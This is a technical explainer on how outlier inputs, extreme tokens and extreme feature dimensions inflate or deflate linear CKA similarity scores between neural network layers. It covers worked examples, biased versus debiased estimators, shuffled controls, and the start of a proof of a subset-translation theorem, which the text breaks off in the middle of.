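# How outliers in activations change linear CKA scores

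## Linear CKA and the kinds of extreme activation

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two layers, from the same neural network or different ones, represent the same set of inputs. The score can depend heavily on a small number of those inputs. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) computed CKA between all the layers of ResNet-164, a very deep image classifier, in three copies that started training from different random weights. The scores suggested that each copy had a long run of consecutive layers with nearly identical representations. They then recomputed the scores for the same trained networks without the 10% of test images that projected most strongly onto the main direction of variation in one of those layers. The pattern vanished in all three copies, and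 in one of them leaving out 1% of the images was enough.

Extreme inputs can also push a score down. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) cites Davari and colleagues for the warning that a few extreme outliers can make two perfectly aligned representations look misaligned. Both problems matter because many researchers use CKA, which *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes as a dominant tool for comparing deep representations.

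### Building the score

When a network processes $n$ inputs, such as the images in a test set, each layer produces a list of numbers for every input, with one number per neuron. Stacking one layer's lists gives the activation matrix $X$, with one row per input and one column per neuron. A second layer gives a matrix $Y$ over the same inputs, possibly with a different number of columns. Matching rows of $X$ and $Y$ belong to the same input, but the columns have no such pairing. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) points out that no direct correspondence exists between the neurons of two networks. Subtracting one matrix from the other would therefore not give a meaningful comparison, even if they had the same number of columns.

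Kornblith et al. (2019) proposed CKA for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. To deal with the missing correspondence, CKA first compares inputs with one another inside each layer, then compares the layers.

The first step is to center each column by subtracting its mean over the $n$ inputs, so that every neuron averages zero. Adding the same vector to every row of a layer then has no effect on the result. From here on, $X$ and $Y$ stand for centered matrices.

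The Gram matrix $K = XX^\top$ is an $n \times n$ table of dot products between the rows of $X$. Entry $K_{ij}$ is large and positive when inputs $i$ and $j$ both lie far from the layer's mean in similar directions, and negative when they lie in opposite directions. The diagonal entry $K_{ii}$ is the squared distance of input $i$ from the mean. The second layer's Gram matrix, $L = YY^\top$, is also $n \times n$, even if the two layers have different numbers of neurons.

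The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 as a statistic for testing independence, multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KL) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}$$

If the activations have not already been centered, the formula becomes $\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$, where the matrix $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ centers them. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) explains that every pair of inputs contributes one product to the sum, so a test set of 10,000 images gives a hundred million terms.

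HSIC grows with the overall size of the activations. CKA removes the size by dividing HSIC by the geometric mean of two further values, the HSIC of each layer with itself. The factors of $(n-1)^2$ cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between $K$ and $L$ when each is unrolled into a vector of $n^2$ numbers. *SOTAlign* (2026) gives a short proof.

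The same number has a second form, which works with neurons instead of inputs. Because $\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top) = \|X^\top Y\|_F^2$, where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, linear CKA equals

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Each entry of $X^\top Y$, divided by $n-1$, is the covariance between one neuron of the first layer and one neuron of the second. The numerator therefore adds up squared covariances over all pairs of neurons, so the score cannot be negative. In practice, one uses whichever form takes less computation. For 10,000 images and two layers of 64 neurons, the Gram form needs tables of 10,000 by 10,000, while the neuron form needs tables of 64 by 64. Kornblith and colleagues note that linear CKA is equivalent to an older statistic, the RV coefficient of Robert and Escoufier (1976).

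### The one-neuron case

Suppose each layer has a single neuron. Then $X$ and $Y$ shrink to two columns of numbers, $x$ and $y$, and the second formula becomes

$$\frac{(x^\top y)^2}{(x^\top x)(y^\top y)} = r^2,$$

the square of the ordinary Pearson correlation. Anyone who has watched one far-off point drag a regression line towards itself knows the weakness of that statistic.

A shared outlier, an input with extreme activations in both representations, can make two unrelated neurons a near-perfect match under linear CKA. For example, if four inputs have activations 1, −1, 1, −1 in one layer and 1, 1, −1, −1 in the other, the correlation and CKA are both zero. Adding a fifth input with activation 10 in both layers and centering again raises $r^2$, and therefore CKA, to 0.91.

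An unshared outlier, extreme in only one of the two representations, lowers CKA instead. If the two neurons have the same activations on the first four inputs (1, −1, 1, −1), CKA on those inputs is 1. Adding a fifth input with activation 10 in one layer and 0 in the other lowers it to 0.05.

### What the score ignores, and what it keeps

Rotating or reflecting a layer's activations does not change CKA. If $U$ is the rotation or reflection matrix, then $(XU)(XU)^\top = XX^\top$, so the Gram matrix stays the same. Reordering the neurons is a special case. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same positive constant does not change CKA either, because the constant cancels between the numerator and denominator.

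Kornblith and colleagues wanted both invariances. Neuron order is arbitrary, and for networks whose initial weights have no preferred direction, training on rotated activations gives the same distribution of outcomes as training on the originals. They deliberately required no more than this, although Raghu and colleagues had argued for invariance to every invertible linear map, including maps that stretch some directions and squash others. That argument is reasonable because the next layer's weights can undo any such map and leave the network's output unchanged. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method that finds maximally correlated combinations of neurons, has this wider invariance.

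Kornblith and colleagues argued against using an index that is invariant to any invertible linear transformation. They proved that when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, such an index gives the same value for every representation of full rank. This can happen in practice, because some convolutional layers have more neurons than their training set has examples. They also argued that stretching a representation matters because the amount of variation along each direction is informative. In the linear case, gradient descent converges first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Networks trained from different random starts also develop similar large principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, so an index should not discard information about how much they vary.

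The difference between the two methods shows up when we write CKA in terms of those directions. Let $u_X^i$ be the $i$-th normalised principal component of $X$, as a vector over inputs, and $\lambda_X^i$ the corresponding eigenvalue of $XX^\top$, which measures how much variance the component explains. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F}\sum_{i,j}\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2\,\lambda_X^i\,\lambda_Y^j,$$

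where $\|K\|_F$ is also the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues $\lambda_X^i$, and $\|L\|_F$ is the same for $Y$.

The mean squared CCA correlation uses the same squared overlaps without the weights $\lambda$. These weights make CKA informative, but they also expose it to outliers, because a direction counts in proportion to its variance whether that variance is spread over thousands of inputs or comes from five of them.

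A matching test persuaded people that linear CKA was useful. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten identical ten-layer convolutional networks from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. For each layer of one network, they used each similarity index to find the most similar layer in another. The correct match is the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA found it 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, 22.2% for HSIC without the normalisation, and at most 15.1% for any variant of CCA. The gap was smaller on transformer encoders, the other architecture they tried, where every index did reasonably well. The test checks only whether the matching layer gets the highest score, and that ranking can be right even when the scores depend on a few unusual images.

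### Heatmaps, minibatches and two estimators

Researchers often publish CKA as a heatmap, a grid with the layers of a network along both axes, from input to output, and one score in each cell. The diagonal is 1 because every layer matches itself. In residual networks, where each block adds its output to its own input, the grid looks like a checkerboard. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trace this pattern to the representations after each addition, which resemble one another more than they resemble those inside the blocks. Heatmaps of very wide or deep networks also show a large square of high scores, the block structure behind the ResNet-164 result. Nguyen and colleagues count every intermediate step as a layer, so ResNet-164 has at least 500 layers and its heatmap has at least 250,000 cells. All of those cells use the same test images,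 so a few bad inputs can affect thousands of cells at once, and agreement among neighbouring cells doesn't rule this out.

A direct calculation at that scale would have to keep the activations of the whole dataset in memory. Nguyen and colleagues instead average HSIC over $k$ small batches and normalise at the end:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{minibatch}} = \frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_b \mathrm{HSIC}_1(K_b,L_b)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_b \mathrm{HSIC}_1(K_b,K_b)}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_b \mathrm{HSIC}_1(L_b,L_b)}}$$

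They used batches of 256 images and went through the test set ten times. They also proved that the result converges to the value that a single batch containing the entire dataset would give.

The subscript in $\mathrm{HSIC}_1$ marks a different estimator. The formula for HSIC given earlier, often written $\mathrm{HSIC}_0$, is the biased estimator. Its sum includes the diagonal products $K_{ii}L_{ii}$, in which each example meets itself. Those products are never negative, even for unrelated layers, so they push the estimate up. The unbiased estimator, due to Song and colleagues, first sets the diagonals of both Gram matrices to zero, giving $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, and then corrects for the centering:

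$$\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij} - \frac{2}{n-2}\sum_i r_i s_i + \frac{\left(\sum_i r_i\right)\left(\sum_i s_i\right)}{(n-1)(n-2)}\right],$$

where $r_i$ and $s_i$ are the sums of row $i$ in $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$.

According to *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), the unbiased estimator removes an excess of order $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs, and this excess is worst when a layer has more neurons than the sample has inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) quotes an approximation for random data that simplifies to $p/(p+n+1)$ for two layers of equal width $p$. Two unrelated layers of 1,000 neurons would score about 0.5 on 1,000 inputs. CKA with the unbiased estimator can be slightly negative, and Murphy and colleagues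 give its range as −1 to 1. People usually call it debiased CKA, which is more accurate than "unbiased" because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not necessarily unbiased. The choice of estimator also matters for outliers, because the most extreme example's largest product is with itself.

### Examples, tokens and features

Work on activations uses the word "outlier" for three different things, and they enter the activation matrix in different places.

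An outlier example is an input whose whole activation vector lies much further from the mean than is typical for the layer. It occupies one row of $X$, and one row and one column of the Gram matrix. Nguyen and colleagues found such images in the ResNet-164 experiment. Most test images had small projections on the first principal component, but some had projections orders of magnitude above the median. Deleting an outlier's row from both activation matrices, centering them again and recomputing CKA shows how much it contributes to the score.

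Extreme tokens are harder to classify because their effect on the matrix depends on how the analyst turns each text into rows. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), or an image into patches, and keeps a separate vector for each, so one text produces many vectors. If every token gets its own row, an extreme token is an outlier example, and $n$ is the number of tokens. If the analyst keeps only one vector per text, such as the last token's, an extreme token anywhere else never enters the matrix directly.

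Mean pooling averages over the tokens to give one row per text, which dilutes an extreme token vector. In a text of 100 tokens, a token vector of length 1,000 adds a vector of length 10 to the average, which may be ordinary for the layer. If every text contains the same extreme vector and all texts are equally long, pooling adds the same amount to every row and centering removes it completely. If the texts differ in length, it does not cancel, because the same token adds a vector of length 100 to the average of a ten-token text and a vector of length 1 to the average of a thousand-token text. Short texts can therefore become outlier examples just because they are short.

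Convolutional image networks raise a similar question, because each layer produces a value for every channel at every position in the image. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual solution of flattening each image's values into one row. Extreme values in one patch of an image then stay in that image's row and increase its norm.

Extreme feature dimensions are columns of $X$, or neurons, whose values are far larger than those of other neurons across many or all inputs. Centering removes the constant part of each neuron's output, so a neuron that outputs 500 for every input contributes nothing. A neuron that swings between −500 and 500 while the others stay near 1 will dominate the score. This can happen without any single input standing out, in which case deleting a few rows would not help. Similar problems can arise without outliers.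 *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that linear CKA responds to unequal scaling of features and to duplicate features, and proves that it can tend to zero for pairs of representations that support the same function.

A single activation value can fall into more than one category. For example, massive activations in transformers are huge values in a few feature dimensions at a few tokens. Whether they produce outlier examples depends on how the analyst turned tokens into rows of the activation matrix.

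## How a few large activations come to dominate the score

The weight of a single outlier example in linear CKA grows with the fourth power of its size. If an input's centered activation vector has length, or norm, $M$, its diagonal entry in the Gram matrix $K$ is $M^2$. CKA divides by the size of $K$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the diagonal entry contributes $M^4$ to that sum. An input with ten times the usual norm therefore contributes a diagonal term ten thousand times the usual one.

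The input also has a dot product with every other input. Each of these equals $M$ times the other input's component along the outlier's direction, so its square grows only as $M^2$. The squared size of the Gram matrix is then

$$\|K\|_F^2 = A + BM^2 + M^4,$$

where $A$ adds up the squared products among the ordinary inputs, and $B$ is twice the sum of the other inputs' squared components along the outlier's direction. For large $M$, the last term outgrows the rest.

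The effect on the score depends on the input's norm in the other layer. If that norm is $M'$, the input adds $M^2M'^2$ to the numerator of CKA. When $M$ and $M'$ are both very large, this term makes up almost all of the numerator and the denominator, so their ratio approaches 1. If the input has an ordinary norm $m$ in the other layer, it adds only $M^2m^2$ to the numerator, while the denominator grows as $M^2\|L\|_F$. Because $\|L\|_F$ includes the inner products of all pairs of inputs, it is usually much larger than $m^2$, and the score falls towards a low limit (given by a theorem in the next section).

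Qian and Pehlevan (2025) found the same powers in a different setting in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*. They wanted to train networks to solve a task in a new way by penalising similarity to a reference network. They rejected CKA as the penalty because a network could lower its score while keeping a copy of the reference solution in a few dimensions, by filling the rest with large, irrelevant activity. Activity of scale $\sigma$ adds a term in $\sigma^2$ to the numerator and a term in $\sigma^4$ to the squared size of the network's own covariance. For large $\sigma$, even if no single input is an outlier, CKA is at most of order $\sqrt{k/P}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions in the solution and $P$ is the number of samples. With three dimensions and 1,000 samples, that is about 0.05 for two networks that contain the same solution.

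### A worked example

This example uses 1,000 inputs and two layers of 100 neurons each. Every activation is an independent random draw with mean 0 and variance 1, so the layers are unrelated. A typical input has norm $\sqrt{100} = 10$ in each layer. The scores for this example come from arithmetic on rounded expected values, not from a trained network.

An ordinary diagonal entry of the Gram matrix is about 100, so its square is about 10,000. In units of 10,000, the 1,000 diagonal entries contribute about 1,000 units to the squared size of the matrix. The off-diagonal entries have squares of only about 100, but there are nearly a million of them, so they contribute about 10,000 units. The total is about 11,000 units.

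In the numerator, the diagonal products are all positive and add up to 1,000 units. The off-diagonal products are positive about as often as negative and roughly cancel. Two unrelated layers therefore have a biased CKA of $1{,}000/11{,}000$, or about 0.09, all of it from the diagonal.

This baseline grows when the diagonal becomes more prominent. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) added random noise, equally strong in every direction, to averaged token representations. Biased CKA rose even though the noise carried no shared information, while debiased CKA did not show this rise.

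Now stretch one input to $t$ times the typical norm in both layers. Its direction doesn't matter in either. Its diagonal term adds $t^4$ units to the numerator and to both squared sizes, and its products with the other inputs add about $20t^2$ units to each squared size. Ignoring small terms,

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{shared}} \approx \frac{1{,}000+t^4}{11{,}000+20t^2+t^4}.$$

When the activations for one of the 1,000 inputs have 10 times the typical norm, the score is 0.48. It rises to 0.90 at 20 times the typical norm and 0.97 at 30 times, although the activations for the other 999 inputs are as unrelated as before.

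For an unshared outlier, start with two identical layers, which score 1, and move one input in one layer to $t$ times the typical norm in a new random direction. The score becomes

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{unshared}} \approx \frac{11{,}000+t^2}{\sqrt{11{,}000\,(11{,}000+20t^2+t^4)}},$$

which gives 0.70, 0.26 and 0.12 at 10, 20 and 30 times the typical norm. The two layers still agree exactly on 999 inputs out of 1,000. Anyone who saw only the score of 0.12 would probably conclude that they had little in common.

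### The same effect in principal components

The earlier formula for CKA in terms of principal components explains why a single direction can decide the score. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, write it with normalised weights:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\,\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2,\qquad a_i=\frac{\lambda_X^i}{\sqrt{\sum_l(\lambda_X^l)^2}},$$

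with $b_j$ defined in the same way for $Y$. The squares of the weights $a_i$ add up to 1. A component therefore counts according to its squared eigenvalue, and large components get more than their share of the variance.

For example, suppose that the first component explains half of a layer's variance and that 100 other components share the rest equally. As fractions of the squared total variance, the first component's squared eigenvalue is 0.25, and the other 100 squared eigenvalues sum to $100 \times 0.005^2 = 0.0025$. The first component therefore accounts for half of the variance but 99% of the sum of squared eigenvalues. If the second layer has the same distribution, the overlap between the two layers' first components has a coefficient of 0.99 in the score, and every other overlap has a coefficient of at most 0.02.

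As the first component's share of the variance approaches 1 in both layers, $a_1$ and $b_1$ approach 1 and all the other weights approach 0. What remains is the limit that Nguyen and colleagues give:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)\to\langle u_X^1,u_Y^1\rangle^2.$$

This is the squared cosine between the two layers' first principal components. Each component is a vector with one entry per input, proportional to that input's projection on the layer's direction of greatest variance. If one input has by far the largest projection, the vector is close to 1 or −1 at that input and close to 0 everywhere else. Two such vectors have a squared cosine near 1 if their large entries are at the same input, and near 0 if they are at different inputs.

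In the worked example, when the outlier has 20 times the typical norm, the first component explains only 29% of the variance but already has 94% of the squared weight. A plot of explained variance would therefore understate how much one input dominates the score.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived and tested the squared dependence directly. They took five sets of brain recordings from monkeys and, in each one, replaced the projections on a single principal component with random noise of the same variance. For CKA between the original and the altered data, they derived

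$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx 1-\frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where $k$ is the component they replaced. The approximation assumes enough samples for the noise to be nearly uncorrelated with the other components, and the measured scores followed it closely. A measure related to Procrustes distance falls only in proportion to $\lambda_k$. Since variance is already the square of activation, a dependence on squared variance is the fourth power again. In the worked example with an outlier at 20 times the typical norm, scrambling the first component in a copy of the layer would lower CKA from 1 to about 0.06, even though 71% of the variance stays exactly as it was.

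Cloos and colleagues also started from random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its CKA with recorded brain activity. The adjusted noise came to match the largest component of the recording first and the smaller ones only at much higher scores. For one recording, the optimised data scored close to 1 but were worse than the recording at encoding which of two tasks the monkey was performing. These data had no planted outliers, so the experiment is evidence only about which directions contribute most to CKA.

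Copying neurons also changes how much weight each feature gets in the score. Suppose two layers carry the same two uncorrelated features. The first layer has ten copies of the first feature and one of the second, and the second layer has one copy of the first and ten of the second. Their CKA is $20/101$, or about 0.20. Adding more copies of the feature that each layer already duplicates moves CKA towards zero, and *Contravariance Theory* shows that duplication alone can reach this limit.

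Using fewer neurons would not reliably reduce an outlier's influence. Sampling half of the neurons at random roughly halves the squared norm of every input, so an outlier spread over many neurons keeps its relative size. Kang and colleagues describe a related threshold for a Gram matrix with one large eigenvalue, above which the leading component computed from a sample of neurons still overlaps substantially with that of the full population. A score that stays similar across random subsets of neurons may therefore depend on the same few inputs in every subset.

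### How large and how many

The size at which outliers take over depends on how the ordinary inputs use their dimensions. The participation ratio measures this. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, define it as

$$\gamma=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

It equals 1 when all the variance lies along one direction, and the number of neurons when the variance is equal in every direction.

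Let $r$ be the root-mean-square norm of the ordinary inputs. The eigenvalues of the Gram matrix add up to its trace, which is the sum of the squared norms, $nr^2$. The squared size of the ordinary part of the matrix is then $n^2r^4/\gamma$, by the definition of $\gamma$.

Now add $k$ outliers that all have norm $M$ and point in the same direction within the layer. Each has a dot product of $M^2$ with itself and with each of the others, so together they fill a $k\times k$ block of the Gram matrix with $M^2$. The squared size of that block is $k^2M^4$. It equals the squared size of the ordinary part when

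$$\frac{M}{r}\approx\sqrt{\frac{n}{k\sqrt{\gamma}}}.$$

$r$ and $\gamma$ describe only the ordinary inputs, since including the outliers would change both. The formula assumes that $k$ is a small fraction of $n$ and leaves out the outliers' products with ordinary inputs. The threshold marks the middle of the transition, so outliers somewhat below it also change the score.

In the worked example, $n=1{,}000$, $k=1$ and $\gamma=100$, and the threshold is 10. At that norm, the shared outlier raised CKA to 0.48 and the unshared one lowered it to 0.70.

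The norm at which a single outlier dominates the score grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. With a participation ratio of $\gamma=100$, this threshold is about 32 times the typical norm among 10,000 inputs and about 316 times among a million. If aligned outliers are a fixed fraction $f$ of the data, however, then $k=fn$ and the threshold becomes $1/\sqrt{f\sqrt{\gamma}}$ times the typical norm. This does not depend on $n$, so a larger test set gives no protection if it contains outliers at the same rate. For example, if 1% of the inputs are aligned outliers and $\gamma$ is again 100, they dominate the score at about 3.2 times the typical norm.

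A layer that spreads its ordinary variance over more dimensions has a lower threshold. Ordinary inputs in such a layer have small dot products with each other, so the ordinary part of the Gram matrix is smaller relative to the outlier's part. If the participation ratio in the worked example were 10 instead of 100, a single outlier would need about 18 times the typical norm to reach the threshold.

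The outliers' directions also matter. If $k$ outliers are mutually perpendicular, their dot products with one another are zero, so they contribute only $kM^4$. Ten perpendicular outliers among the 1,000 inputs reach the threshold at 5.6 times the typical norm, compared with 3.2 times for ten aligned ones. The outliers have to be aligned within each layer, but their shared direction can differ between layers because CKA does not match neurons one to one across layers.

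The dominant datapoints that Nguyen and colleagues found in image networks are of the aligned kind, with activation vectors that had large norms and pointed in similar directions. The very large multiples reported for these images can't be compared directly with the threshold, because they are multiples of the typical projection on the first principal component, while the threshold is a multiple of the typical norm. In the worked example, a typical input divides its norm of 10 among 100 directions, so its projection on any one of them is about 1. An outlier with 3.2 times the typical norm has a projection of 32 along its own direction, which is about 32 times the typical projection. Projections a hundred or more times the typical one would therefore be well past the threshold for 1% of the data, although the conversion may differ in a real layer, which has its own participation ratio.

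### Why centering does not help

Subtracting each neuron's mean barely shrinks an outlier. Among 1,000 inputs, a single one with an activation norm of 200 shifts the mean by a vector of length 0.2. After centering, the outlier still has a norm of 199.8, and the ordinary inputs, which typically have a norm of 10, have each moved by 0.2.

Centering shrinks a group of outliers more than a single outlier, but still only slightly. If a fraction $f$ of the inputs lies at distance $M$ in one direction, centering leaves those inputs at $(1-f)M$ and moves the others $fM$ in the opposite direction. For example, if 10 of 1,000 inputs are outliers at distance 200, centering leaves them at 198.

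Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation is a stronger step, but whether it works depends on how the outlier's activation is spread across neurons. Suppose an outlier of norm 200 has an activation of 20 in each of 100 neurons. The variance of every neuron rises from 1 to about 1.4, and dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the outlier and the ordinary inputs by the same factor, so CKA stays the same. If the whole 200 is in one neuron instead, that neuron's variance rises to about 41, and the division reduces the 200 to about 31. The outlier then has about three times the typical norm instead of 20 times. This step also changes what the score measures, because it discards the differences in variance between neurons.

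### What the unbiased estimator changes

A lone shared outlier raises the score through one diagonal entry, and the unbiased estimator of HSIC leaves the diagonal out. Statisticians had already left it out for a different reason. *Tests of independence and Beyond* (Josse and Holmes, 2013) recounts how Smilde and colleagues traced the inflated values of the RV coefficient, which is equivalent to linear CKA, to the diagonals of the two Gram matrices. They simulated two initially unrelated tables with a fixed number of samples and raised the correlation between them step by step. The ordinary coefficient rose only from 0.85 to 0.99, while a version without the diagonal rose from 0 to 1.

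Chun and colleagues split the biased estimator into an off-diagonal sum and a diagonal sum, and note that the diagonal sum shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. With thousands of ordinary inputs, the diagonal sum is too small to matter, but it does matter in a finite sample with an extreme input. In the worked example with a shared outlier at 20 times the typical norm, the diagonal supplies about 161,000 of the 179,000 in each squared size.

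Without the diagonal, the shared outlier has only its products with ordinary inputs, and between unrelated layers these roughly cancel in the numerator. The score stays near 0 at every norm considered here. Two shared outliers are enough to undo the protection if they are aligned within each layer. Their dot product with each other is $M^2$ and lies off the diagonal, where the estimator keeps it. It appears twice, so the pair adds $2t^4$ units to the numerator and to both squared sizes:

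$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{pair}}\approx\frac{2t^4}{10{,}000+40t^2+2t^4}.$$

At 20 times the typical norm, this is 0.92.

The estimator's centering step does not remove the pair of outliers either. In the version that Murphy and colleagues reproduce from Székely and Rizzo, this step subtracts the row sum and the column sum, each divided by $n-2$, from each off-diagonal entry, then adds a small term based on the sum of all entries. For two outliers of norm 200, the shared entry is 40,000, and centering reduces it by about 80.

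With the unbiased estimator, an outlier in only one layer still lowers the score, but more slowly than with the biased one. If its norm is $t$ times the typical norm, its inner products with ordinary inputs add $20t^2$ units to the squared size of that layer and almost nothing to the numerator. For two otherwise identical layers, the score is then $1/\sqrt{1+0.002t^2}$. At $t = 20$ this is 0.75, compared with 0.26 for the biased estimator. If two inputs are outliers of this size in the same direction in one layer, their inner product with each other brings back the $t^4$ term and the score drops to 0.17.

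| Norm of the outlier, relative to typical | 10 times | 20 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated layers, one shared outlier, biased | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Unrelated layers, one shared outlier, unbiased | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Unrelated layers, two aligned shared outliers, unbiased | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Identical layers, one input moved in one layer, biased | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
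| Identical layers, one input moved in one layer, unbiased | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The choice of estimator hardly matters for larger groups of outliers. A group of $k$ aligned outliers has $k^2$ entries in its block of the Gram matrix, $k$ of them on the diagonal. Leaving out the diagonal, as the unbiased estimator does, removes half of the block for a pair but only 1% for a group of 100. This explains how Nguyen and colleagues could use the unbiased estimator throughout and still get heatmaps that depended on a small share of the images.

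A pair of outliers can also make the unbiased score strongly negative. If their activations point the same way in one layer and in opposite directions in the other, their dot product is positive in the first Gram matrix and negative in the second. When both outliers have 20 times the typical norm, unbiased CKA is about −0.92 for otherwise unrelated layers. The biased score is close to 0 because it also includes the diagonal products, which are positive and cancel the negative off-diagonal ones.

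When there are very few outliers, their effect on a minibatch CKA score depends heavily on chance, because the product of two inputs is computed only if they fall into the same batch. With 10,000 images in random batches of 256, a given pair shares a batch in about 2.6% of passes through the data. Over ten passes, the chance that this happens at least once is about 23%. Most runs would therefore leave the pair out, and a run that included it would give it too much weight. A group of 100 aligned images has a much steadier effect on the score, because it contains 4,950 pairs, of which an average of about 126 share a batch in each pass.

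The estimator is unbiased only with respect to the sampling of inputs. Chun and colleagues show that when researchers record only some of the neurons, its scores are too low on average, even for two populations that match perfectly.

### Shuffled controls

Researchers often compare a CKA score with the score they get after shuffling the rows of one activation matrix, so that matching rows no longer belong to the same input. Murphy and colleagues recommend this control, which detects the bias that comes from the diagonal. It misses shared outliers because shuffling separates the outliers in one matrix from those in the other.

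Josse and Holmes give the average biased score over all possible shuffles:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{\gamma_X\gamma_Y}}{n-1},$$

where $\gamma_X$ and $\gamma_Y$ are the participation ratios of the two layers as measured on the sample, outliers included. In the worked example without outliers, both are about 91 (slightly below 100 because the sample is finite), and the formula returns the baseline of 0.09. With an outlier at 20 times the typical norm in each layer, both fall to about 11, and the average shuffled score falls to 0.011. The outlier thus raises the real score to 0.90 and lowers the control at the same time, so the comparison looks more convincing than it would without the outlier.

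The average does not show how lopsided the distribution of shuffled scores is. In 999 shuffles out of 1,000, the two outliers land on different rows and the score is about 0.01. In the remaining one, they land on the same row and the score is about 0.9. *Exact first moments of the RV coefficient by invariant orthogonal integration* (2022) shows that, for unrelated data, the skewness of the score is proportional to the product of the skewnesses of the two sets of eigenvalues. One very large eigenvalue in each layer makes both eigenvalue skewnesses large. A permutation test, which measures how often a shuffled score is at least as high as the real one, would give a p-value of about 0.001 here. That result is correct, since the two layers do respond strongly to the same input, but it gives no information about the other 999 inputs.

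A few large activations can also dominate the debiased score. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* reports shuffled scores of at most 0.00054 for debiased CKA on 25,000 inputs, which is good evidence that the estimator has no remaining upward bias. But the shuffled scores would also have been close to zero if a few aligned outliers had determined the unshuffled scores, so they don't rule out that possibility.

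## A theorem on moving part of the data

In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022, presented at ICLR 2023), Davari, Horoi and colleagues worked out how low linear CKA goes when two representations are identical except that some of the inputs have moved very far in one of them. Their theorem covers moving any part of the data, and a single outlier is a special case.

Take a centered activation matrix $X$ with $n$ inputs and $p$ neurons. Pick a subset $S$ containing a share $\rho$ of the inputs, and a direction $v$ (a vector of length 1). Now make a copy of $X$ in which the inputs in $S$ stay where they are and every other input moves a distance $c$ along $v$. Davari and colleagues call this a subset translation. At $c=0$ the copy matches the original and CKA is 1. As $c$ grows without limit,

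$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{CKA}(X,X_{S,v,c})=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar x_S\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{\gamma}.$$

Here $\bar x_S$ is the mean activation vector of the inputs in $S$, $\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2$ is the mean squared norm over all inputs, and $\gamma$ is the participation ratio of $X$. The limit does not depend on $v$, the direction in which the inputs move.

Theorem 1 assumes that $S$ holds at most half of the inputs, and Corollary 2 removes that restriction. After centering, moving everything outside $S$ by $c$ is the same as moving $S$ by $-c$, and the formula gives the same value whichever group we call $S$.

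### The proof

The copy has to be centered first. Its mean has shifted by $(1-\rho)c$ along $v$, so subtracting the mean puts an input in $S$ at $x-(1-\rho)cv$ and an input outside $S$ at $x+\rho cv$.

Next, split the pairs of inputs into three groups and keep only the highest power of $c$ in each dot product:

| Pair | Leading term of the dot product in the copy |
|---|---|
| Both in $S$ | $(1-\rho)^2c^2$ |
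| One in $S$, one outside | $-\rho(1-\rho)c^2$ |
| Both outside $S$ | $\rho^2c^2$ |

The numerator of CKA multiplies each of these dot products by the same pair's dot product in $X$, which is fixed, so the numerator grows as $c^2$. The denominator contains the square root of the sum of their squares, so it also grows as $c^2$. If we divide both by $c^2$, the terms with lower powers of $c$ vanish in the limit. The leading terms depend on $v$ only through its dot product with itself, which is 1.

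Adding up what remains, and writing $R$ for the inputs outside $S$, gives

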